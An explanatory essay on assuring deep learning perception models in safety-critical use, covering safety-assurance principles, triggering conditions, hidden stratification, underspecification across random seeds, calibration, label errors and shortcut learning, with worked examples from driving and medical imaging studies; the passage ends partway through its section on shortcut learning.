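# Assuring deep learning perception in high-stakes use when its weaknesses are hard to expose

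## What does it mean to assure a perception model, and why is it harder than assuring other software?

A perception model is a neural network that takes sensor data, such as a camera image, radar return or medical scan, and outputs a description of the world, like "pedestrian ahead" or "tumour, upper left lung". Engineers now build these models into cars, drones, avionics and medical imaging equipment, where a wrong output can injure or kill someone. Assuring a perception model means establishing justified confidence that the system containing it is acceptably safe for a stated use.

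The word "acceptably" is there because no system is free of risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe once that risk is below the level society tolerates in the given setting. That level can differ for the same aircraft in commercial and military use.

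A safety claim also needs limits. In driving, these limits are called the operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. A safety claim for an automated car built for highways does not cover mountain roads. The domain is a coarse description, though. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that engineers can list road types, weather and kinds of traffic, but not every way an intersection might look to a camera. Engineers use the domain to decide where to collect data, and the fine detail comes from whatever the cameras happen to record there.

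### From labelled images to a steering command

To train a perception model, people first label a collection of images by drawing a box around every object and giving each box a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car". The network then computes its own boxes and classes for each image through a long chain of arithmetic, whose result depends on millions or even billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A formula called the loss measures how far this output is from the labels, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many rounds over the whole collection, the output mostly agrees with the labels. In symbols, training adjusts the weights to minimise (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the network, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its label, L the loss and n the number of images. Every image counts equally in this average.

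No one writes down what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers test the trained model on held-out images, which come from the same source as the training images but were not used in training.

The labels used to train and test a perception model can be wrong. A missing or misplaced box can damage the model in training and distort its score in testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that training needs so much data that developers often have another AI system label it, and they decline to call such data high quality.

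In a car, perception is an early step in a longer process. Perception models extract objects, lanes and signs from raw sensor data. The typical architecture that the National Academies reproduce has eight separate vision components for this. Other software combines their outputs into a world model, a running record of what is around the car and where. A decision system uses the world model to choose a manoeuvre, such as moving into the gap between two cars, and an execution system works the accelerator, brakes and steering.

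Everything after perception depends on the world model that perception produces. Conventional software can check a planned manoeuvre against that model and reject it if it would cause a collision, and engineers know how to make this check very reliable. But if a pedestrian is missing from the model, a manoeuvre that would hit them passes the check.

### Five principles, and what happens to them

Bloomfield and Rushby write that assuring ordinary software has traditionally required near-complete knowledge of how the critical parts of a system work, what hazards they bring and why the safeguards hold. Testing supports this knowledge but cannot replace it, because the failure rates that safety requires are too low to measure by testing alone.

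Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, condense the standards for aircraft, railways, cars and industrial equipment into four principles and a fifth that applies across them, together called "4+1". They illustrate the principles with failures of conventional software, which makes it easy to see how a trained network differs. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, argue that gaps in assurance for AI-based systems must be closed before these systems can reach an integrity comparable to that of conventional ones.

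The first principle is that safety requirements must address the ways software can contribute to hazards. Some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, registered one keystroke several times, so that a rate of 10 millilitres per hour could become 100. Once someone has thought of this hazard, it is easy to write the requirement that each key press enter only one digit. A requirement to detect pedestrians is harder to write, because it must settle whether to count a person in a wheelchair or someone half hidden by a van. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which appeared on the streets after many datasets were complete. A detector trained on those datasets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian, although the rider moves much faster than one. Nor can the requirement be written in terms of pixels, since nobody can state which arrangements of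 pixels contain a person.

So the training examples serve as the specification. The National Academies say this explicitly, and add that such a specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. It therefore differs from the intent, which is what people want from the detector, in ways that no one can fully list. But learning from examples is also what makes neural networks useful, because it lets them handle tasks that no one has managed to describe explicitly.

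The second principle is that engineers must preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it into smaller, more technical ones. An Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw in 1993 had a sound high-level requirement that the thrust reversers and spoilers stay off until the aircraft was on the ground. The detailed version defined "on the ground" as more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side on a very wet runway. Only one landing gear bore weight, and its wheel slid over the water without spinning up, so the software followed its specification exactly and blocked both braking systems. Two of the 70 people on board died.

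Afterwards, investigators could point to the condition in which the intent had got lost. For perception models, for a long time, nobody had even written the chain down. *The Missing Link*, a proposal on safety cases for automated driving, observed that safety requirements applied to the whole vehicle while the evidence for a perception component concerned only its own performance, with no argument joining the two. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, have since built such an argument for a system that keeps a car centred in its highway lane:

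- The car must stay within its safe area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- The perception system's estimate of the car's sideways position must therefore not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 camera frames in a row, about 1.4 seconds.
- The network must therefore find more than 91.0 percent of the lane markings that exist (its recall), and more than 99.5 percent of the markings it reports must be real (its precision).

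This is progress, but setting such numbers takes a lot of judgement. Under the study's model of how errors build up over successive frames, accuracy needed to be at least 97.3 percent. Shahbeigi and colleagues settled on 88.9 percent, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and validation results. That allows about four times as many wrong frames. The chain also does not extend inside the network. No weight or group of weights corresponds to "recall above 91.0 percent", so a reviewer cannot inspect the network to find where it meets or fails the requirement.

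The third principle is that the software must satisfy its requirements. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because a software error shut down its descent engines too early, and the investigation judged the testing of its touchdown sensing inadequate. In conventional software, an error like this is in a specific place in the code, so an engineer who finds it can correct it and show that it is gone. A perception model will always have some residual errors, because distant objects and fog make images ambiguous, the training data has gaps, and training favours common cases over rare ones. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that designers must plan for this. A requirement on such a model therefore has to specify a tolerable error rate, and the evidence that the model meets it is statistical and only as good as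 the sample it comes from. Errors are also harder to repair, because adding training data for a neglected group of objects changes weights that the network uses for everything else, which can affect its performance on other cases.

Under the fourth principle, engineers must identify and mitigate anything hazardous the software might do, including side effects of its design that no requirement mentions. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur produced false alerts and dangerous autopilot actions. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. But a restart erased the record of the fault, so when a second accelerometer failed, the software went back to using the first. Nobody had anticipated this, though a systematic review of the design might have revealed it.

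A trained network has no comparable design to inspect. It learns its internal features during training, and people cannot analyse or interpret most of them. The National Academies cite a classifier for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence for a bear. No engineer had chosen that cue, so no design document would have mentioned it. Abrecht and colleagues also warn that two networks can reach the same score and have completely different weaknesses, so even a thorough study of one may reveal little about its successor.

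The "+1" principle is that the more software contributes to the risk, the more confidence its developers must establish. The flight computer of the Boeing 777 has no fallback, so its makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the computerised protection system needed less assurance because the risk was split between it and a hard-wired backup. A car's perception model has a role much closer to the flight computer's, but the evidence for it is statistical, which is weaker. Adding a backup like Sizewell's is also hard, because the backup would need its own perception to know where pedestrians are.

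### From a weakness to a hazard

Engineers in the car industry distinguish dangers that arise when something breaks from those that arise when everything works as built but is still not good enough. The taxonomy in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts a worn-out light detector or a firmware crash in the first group, which the standard ISO 26262 covers. Spray that scatters a laser beam, or dirt on a radar cover, belongs to the second. A cracked lens that lets moisture in belongs partly to both. The second group has a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which addresses hazards that arise from insufficient specification or insufficient performance. Most weaknesses of perception models fall in this group, since a network that misses a pedestrian has usually computed what its weights dictate and has not malfunctioned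 in any ordinary sense.

ISO 21448 describes how such a weakness leads to harm as a chain of cause and effect, which a stop sign example from Abrecht and colleagues illustrates. Suppose the training data contains no stop signs of a certain design. The network then has a latent insufficiency, but the car can drive for months without error on roads that have no such sign. When the car reaches an intersection that has one, the sign is the triggering condition, the circumstance in the world that turns the latent weakness into a wrong output. The network fails to detect the sign, so the sign is missing from the world model, the decision system does not brake, and the car enters the intersection at speed. Only this last step is hazardous behaviour, and whether anyone gets hurt still depends on the cross traffic.

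A perception error does not always make the car behave unsafely. If the network instead mistakes the unfamiliar sign for another sign that also requires a stop, its output is just as wrong, but the car still stops.

A triggering condition can be mundane. The CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a glossary for automated driving, describes an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The weakness may also lie in what the developers specified. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a car passing a row of parked vehicles with a pedestrian hidden behind one of them. The developers' description of the environment did not include hidden areas, so the car could not allow for someone stepping out of one. Tracing the chain of causes back shows that the training set must contain labelled occluded areas.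 The scheme is useful in practice because very different triggers can produce the same wrong output but need different repairs.

### Which errors matter

Counting wrong outputs is a poor way to measure danger because a wrong output does not by itself create a hazard, and it matters how long the errors last. In the lane-keeping study, the tracking software may bridge a gap in detections for up to 0.94 seconds by extrapolating from earlier frames, so a single missed marking does no harm, but a long run of them can take the car off the road. Shahbeigi and colleagues concede that when a particular input or a gap in the dataset causes the failure, it can be certain to persist until someone fixes the cause, and an average error rate offers no protection against such a failure.

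How dangerous a perception error is depends on where it occurs and what type it is. Missing a pedestrian on the sidewalk may have no consequence, while missing one in the car's path can be fatal. Classifying a person as road is far more dangerous than classifying a bus as a truck. Standard training and standard scores don't account for these differences. Two detectors that each miss 10 objects out of 1,000 both score 99 percent, even if one misses ten parked cars at the far end of the street and the other misses nine parked cars and a child eight metres ahead.

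Engineers can give dangerous errors more weight in training and testing, and Abrecht and colleagues recommend such safety-aware measures. These help with dangers that have already been identified, but context makes the weighting harder. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving models under sensor noise, found that a single noise limit was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. It also argues that two disturbances with the same average error can carry different risks if the failures from one are concentrated in severe cases.

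Dangerous scenes may also be harder to perceive, a link that *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) builds into its estimate of accident rates. The probability that a scene is dangerous and the model misses something in it is P(danger) × P(miss | danger), where the second factor is the miss rate within dangerous scenes. A held-out test measures P(miss), the rate over all scenes. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand overall, but one in fifty at rainy crossings after dark, where a collision is most likely. The overall figure then understates the miss rate at those crossings by a factor of twenty.

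An assessor needs the second factor but usually has the first kind of number. Why can we learn so little about the cases that matter from a good score, even on a large, properly run test? How can something like snow in the background determine a model's answer? If nobody can check the requirement by inspecting the weights, and some errors will always remain, what evidence would be enough to deploy such a system around people?

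## Why can a model pass its tests and still hide serious weaknesses?

A held-out test measures how often a model is right on images from the same source as its training images. It estimates the risk R_P(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], the average loss of the model f over images X and labels Y from P, the distribution that supplied the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good result as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P. The contract does not cover performance on any particular kind of image, or on data from other sources.

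A large test can give a precise estimate of a model's accuracy on images from the same source. If a model classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, its accuracy on further images from that source very probably lies between 94.6 and 95.4 percent. This calculation assumes that the test images are independent of one another and of the training data, which is often untrue of video. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so splitting frames at random puts near copies of the training images in the test set. The makers of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes that Abrecht and colleagues cite, avoided this by keeping all the images from any one city in the same split. Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable, because developers keep the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds, the score no longer measures performance on unfamiliar images.

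### Averages hide small groups

Suppose 20 of the 10,000 test images show a wheelchair user, and the model misses half of them. Those 10 errors lower its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The margin of error above is about four times as large, so the overall score cannot distinguish this model from one that finds every wheelchair user. Scoring the 20 images separately would reveal a problem but not its size, because 10 misses out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between 27 and 73 percent. Separate scoring also requires that someone thought to label the images that show wheelchair users.

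A subset of inputs that share a property, like these 20 images, is a slice. Medical labels conceal many slices, because a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and vary in how dangerous they are. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found one such case in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They tested how well a standard network recognised pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Pneumothorax can kill if untreated, and the usual treatment is a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray.

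The network had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and found that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then sorted all the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80 percent of the cases had drains, the overall AUC mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, and the network was much worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis.

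The drain is a shortcut, a cue that goes with the label without being part of the disease, but a model can do badly on a slice of cases even without a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1 percent of all fractures, but only 90.0 percent of subtle ones and 91.1 percent of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Subtle fractures made up 6 percent of the total, so they barely affected the average, although they are presumably the ones doctors would most want help finding.

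Hospitals can compare a model's results by age, sex or scanner only if somebody has recorded the attribute. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the information that developers have. Some depend on properties of the image signal that no clinical log contains, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Even a known subgroup can be too small to guide development. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), each minority group had only two validation images, which the researchers used to choose among many versions of a model. With enough versions, one may get both images right by luck. The validation scores greatly overestimated performance on the test data and sometimes pointed to the wrong settings.

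### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues trace many failures after deployment to underspecification. Training searches a family F of possible networks for one with low risk, and usually a great many of them are about equally good. These form the set F* = {f ∈ F : R_P(f) ≤ R_min + ε}, where R_min is the lowest risk available and ε is a difference too small to matter. The networks in F* score about the same on a held-out test but can behave very differently on data from outside the distribution P. Which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training images.

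This can happen even in a simple model of an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak, case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D. That rate is 0.3 per day if β = 1.3 and D = 1, and also if β = 0.35 and D = 20, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But the outbreak peaks with about 3 percent of the population infected at once under the first pair and about 58 percent under the second. Counting the early cases more carefully would not settle which pair is right.

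To look for the same problem in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million other images, by continuing its training on ImageNet. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. Some used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage. Another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar kinds of objects in varied settings and positions.

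| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy in percent (standard deviation across copies) | BiT: mean accuracy in percent (standard deviation across copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

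Across copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. Copies that did slightly better on ordinary images were not reliably better on damaged ones, so picking the top scorer would not have helped. However, a network with 20 percent accuracy on pixelated images is useless for them whatever its seed. On ObjectNet, the spread in accuracy was small, but the copies differed more on individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51 percent of ObjectNet images, compared with 16 percent on ImageNet. For BiT, the figures were 25 and 6 percent.

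The medical experiment is closer to a real deployment. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random initialisation. They tested the copies on 3,712 images from familiar types of camera and 287 images from a type absent from the training data. Results vary more by chance in a smaller sample, but the AUC still varied more between copies on the unfamiliar camera after allowing for this (p = 0.007). A clinic that bought such a camera could therefore get a better or worse diagnostic tool depending on the random initialisation, and the original test would not reveal the difference.

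These results date from 2020. The seed matters much less for some newer networks, which were pretrained on larger and more varied collections of images. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) compared networks on pictures in a style missing from their training data, such as sketches. Across three seeds, ResNet-50's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.19 points on familiar styles and 1.32 on the new one. For the more recent ConvNeXt-small, the figures were 0.09 and 0.15. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) likewise reports very little variation across three seeds, but a huge gap in robustness between networks with different pretraining data.

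Repeating training with three random seeds can easily miss an occasional bad run. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes networks that started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training images. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did substantially worse on all of them. The amount of variation between seeds also depends on the network, even for the same task. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained networks on chest X-rays, using three new seeds for each. The standard deviation of the AUC was at most 0.001 for two of the networks and 0.014 for the most sensitive one.

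Models that perform similarly on a test can still give the same patient different diagnoses. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 pretrained networks on five kinds of medical image, with 50 copies of each combination of network and dataset. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 from the best copy in their group, partly because the test sets were small. Even when accuracy differed by up to 16 percent among copies of one breast ultrasound network, the tests could not separate them. Yet the share of patients whose diagnosis depended on which copy a hospital used ranged from 1.2 percent for one blood cell network to 50 percent for one breast ultrasound network.

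Larger networks reduced this arbitrariness only where they were also more accurate. On one type of retinal scan, a network with nearly four times as many weights raised accuracy from 86.7 to 91.1 percent, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and the share with full agreement hardly changed, although the disagreements now affected different patients.

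Underspecification also makes it harder to show that one design is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation between seeds to the usual uncertainty from a finite test set: SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B², where δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across seeds for designs A and B. Studies of medical imaging have reported values between 0.002 and 0.024. If both are 0.01, they alone produce a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which extra test images will not reduce. In the paper's simulations, a design then needed a lead of more than 3 points to be confidently judged better. The paper's estimates come from datasets of a few hundred images, so they may overstate the problem for larger datasets.

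Retraining a network, even with the same code and data, produces another member of F*, so the old network's test results do not necessarily apply to the new one.

### Conditions the test set lacks

Some weaknesses go undetected because the test set contains no example of the condition that would reveal them. If a condition appears in one image in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 images has a 90 percent chance of missing it. Roads produce many conditions this rare, and if there were a thousand of them, about one image in a hundred would show one. Abrecht and colleagues warn that these conditions matter for safety, since a rare event with severe consequences can contribute as much risk as a frequent, milder one.

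Collecting more images in the same way does not necessarily expose a network's weaknesses. If the recording cars never drove in snow, neither the training set nor the test set contains snow, so the test score does not measure how well the network handles it. After the recording ends, seasons change, sensors age and new kinds of vehicle appear. A different camera, or different processing of the same camera's signal, can also produce images unlike those in the test set. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, rate a failure to detect objects in unseen conditions as a potentially fatal hazard for automated cars. Developers can add rare conditions to a test set, but only the ones they have thought of.

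### Confident errors

Hidden weaknesses matter more because a classifier can be wrong with high confidence. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. The network computes a number z_k for each class k and converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1 with the softmax formula, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Suppose a network is trained to recognise only pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and a horse walks onto the road. If the horse's shape produces the numbers 4, 1 and 0 for those classes, the network classifies it as a pedestrian with 94 percent confidence. The formula divides all the confidence among the three classes, even when none of them is right.

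A network is calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence, for example, 90 percent should be correct. Abrecht and colleagues write that neural networks' confidence estimates are typically poorly calibrated without an explicit correction, and that calibration degrades on data unlike the training data. D'Amour and colleagues give an example with their retinal networks. They plotted confidence against actual results for two copies that differed only in their seed. The two copies' curves were nearly identical for each of the four familiar camera types but markedly different for the unfamiliar one. A developer who had checked calibration only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either copy.

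Calibration is also an average, so like accuracy, it can hide poor performance on part of the data. Suppose a network makes 1,000 detections, each with 90 percent confidence, 900 by day and 100 at night. If 855 of the daytime detections and 45 of the night ones are correct, 900 are correct overall and the network looks perfectly calibrated. But 55 percent of its night detections are wrong, despite their 90 percent confidence.

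*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a case in which an autonomous system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world while its software keeps running normally. Pavlitska and colleagues note that perception networks can assign high confidence even to physically absurd outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air. Software can check for such outputs, but a missed pedestrian is harder to catch because the detector produces no box or confidence score to check.

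Comparing several networks can expose doubtful answers, since a case on which they disagree should be checked again. This method fails when they all make the same mistake. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 copies of a network misclassified in the same way, and neither the choice of seed nor a vote among the copies would have revealed those errors.

### Errors in the labels

A test compares the network's answers with labels, so it can only find errors where the labels are right. Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in a set of images taken at dusk. The labellers overlook the 20 who are hardest to see, and the network misses the same 20 and five others. Its measured recall is 94 percent, because it found 75 of the 80 labelled pedestrians, but its true recall is 75 percent. If an improved network found some of the 20, the test would count them as false alarms, and the network's score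 could fall.

Random label errors mostly add noise to a test score, but errors on images that both labellers and networks find hard inflate it. Developers of driving systems often use another AI system to produce the labels, which increases this risk because the two networks may make the same mistakes. Abrecht and colleagues add that bad labels can lead developers to select the wrong network.

Label errors also tend to cluster in particular slices. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a public set of limb X-rays, with each case labeled "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist's review found that the labels correctly marked 92 percent of fractures as abnormal, but only 60 percent of cases of degenerative joint disease. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease, though the disease's subtle visual signs probably also contributed to the lower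 score. The harm here is likely to be small because the disease is rarely urgent, and the researchers suspect that radiologists leave out findings they consider unimportant. But a developer who relied on the labels would not know which findings had been left out.

### When test accuracy carries over

Even so, held-out accuracy often predicts accuracy on data from other sources well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on held-out data from the training source and on data from a different one. In many cases, plotting the two accuracies against each other after a standard rescaling put the models almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a fresh collection of similar photographs, the held-out score accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in the new score (R² = 0.996). For satellite images from later years,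 scored on the worst-performing region, R² was 0.984. Accuracy usually dropped on the new data, but by a predictable amount, and models with higher held-out accuracy generally did better on the new data too.

A simple mathematical model suggests when to expect this. Let each image be a point in d dimensions, with the two classes forming round clouds around the centres μ and −μ. On the new data the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the clouds widen by a factor γ. Miller and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's two accuracies then satisfy

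Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α/γ is 0.7, for instance, raising held-out accuracy from 95 to 99 percent raises accuracy on the new data from about 88 to 95 percent. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. In many dimensions, a random direction hardly touches the particular features on which one classifier relies. When the shift does affect those features, the line can disappear.

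Miller and colleagues trained networks to find breast cancer in tissue slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another, where staff stained and imaged the tissue differently. Networks with 95 percent held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent at the new hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make held-out accuracy a better predictor of accuracy at the new hospital. Training on heavily altered copies of the slides reduced the variation but did not remove it.

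The straight lines are also compatible with the results on random seeds. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracies differed widely, and in that case a better model tends to be better everywhere. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose accuracies were within a fraction of a point of each other, too close for the line to predict much difference between them. A developer choosing among finished models is usually comparing candidates that are similarly close.

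A strong correlation between models' accuracy on their original data and on new data can hide a large set of images on which the relation reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Accuracy on the original data and on the new images had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for images on which the relation reversed and found 55,000, about three quarters of the new images, with a correlation of −0.60. On these images, models that did better on the original data tended to do worse. The overall correlation stayed positive because those models gained more on the remaining quarter than they lost on the rest.

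A search like this could find a pattern in pure noise, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. A higher share of the affected images came from patients with certain diseases of the lining of the lungs. The size of the reversed subset varied greatly. In a benchmark of objects in different artistic styles, a clear reversal appeared only in subsets of less than a tenth of the images. Even there, the researchers could select a subset containing 60 percent of the images in which the two accuracies were essentially unrelated.

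Wrong training labels can reverse the relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on changed data for a whole dataset. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to read handwritten digits whose colour was partly a clue to the answer. Networks with higher held-out accuracy were also more accurate on digits where colour was less informative when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate on them when many were. The choice of benchmarks may also have made the relation look more dependable than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks leave out the harmful changes they are supposed to test.

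Other methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current versions fail when the data is grouped by both category and an attribute strongly correlated with it, as chest drains are with pneumothorax. When the researchers split one dataset by category alone, without such a correlation, the same kind of method ranked models reasonably well. These predictions are therefore least trustworthy for a model that has learned to rely on the drain.

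## How do models come to rely on details that should not matter?

A network can come to rely on a chest drain because training rewards any cue that predicts the label, whether or not the cue is related to the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. A network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, position or number of white pixels, and the training data did not show which rule people intended.

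The held-out pictures had the same arrangement, so a network using any of the three rules would have passed the test, and this one did well. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned where stars appear rather than what they look like.

### A worked example

Suppose half of 10,000 chest X-rays show a disease. A mark in the corner appears on 95 percent of the sick patients' images and 5 percent of the healthy patients' images. The disease also leaves a faint sign in the lung. A network would classify 95 percent of the images correctly using only the mark, compared with 90 percent using only the sign.

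If their errors are independent, combining the mark and the sign is no more accurate than using the mark alone. The odds that the mark is right are 19 to 1, and the odds for the sign are 9 to 1, so when they disagree, the mark is more likely to be right. The most accurate rule therefore gives the same answer as the mark for every patient. It also scores 95 percent on the held-out test, where the images have the same marks.

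Suppose a hospital stops using the mark. The network treats the missing mark as evidence of health that outweighs a visible sign of disease, so it classifies everyone as healthy. Its accuracy falls to 50 percent, and it misses every sick patient. A network that used only the sign would still be 90 percent accurate.

The mark also weakens the pressure to learn the sign. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the confidence the network gives to the right class. Learning the sign alone reduces this loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.325, a drop of 0.368. If the network already uses the mark, learning the sign as well reduces the loss from 0.199 to 0.119, a drop of 0.080, which is about a fifth as large. Geirhos and colleagues write that training with cross-entropy tends to make networks stop learning once they have found a simple predictor,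 and that the usual training algorithms favour simple functions anyway. The mark is a much simpler predictor than the sign, because it is sharp and always in the same corner, while the sign is a faint shadow in a lung.

### Hospitals, ink and COVID-19

In a study of pneumonia detection, the detail that should not have mattered was the hospital an X-ray came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two sources combined, but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. It was also lower on each training source alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

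The combined score was higher because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network can easily do this, since another network that the team trained to recognise the hospital was correct on more than 99.9 percent of images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty.

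To check that the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia prevalence, NIH / Mount Sinai (percent) | AUC on both familiar sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
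| 9 / 1 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1 / 9.9 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was more predictive of the diagnosis, the network did better on the familiar sources and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern was the same in both directions.

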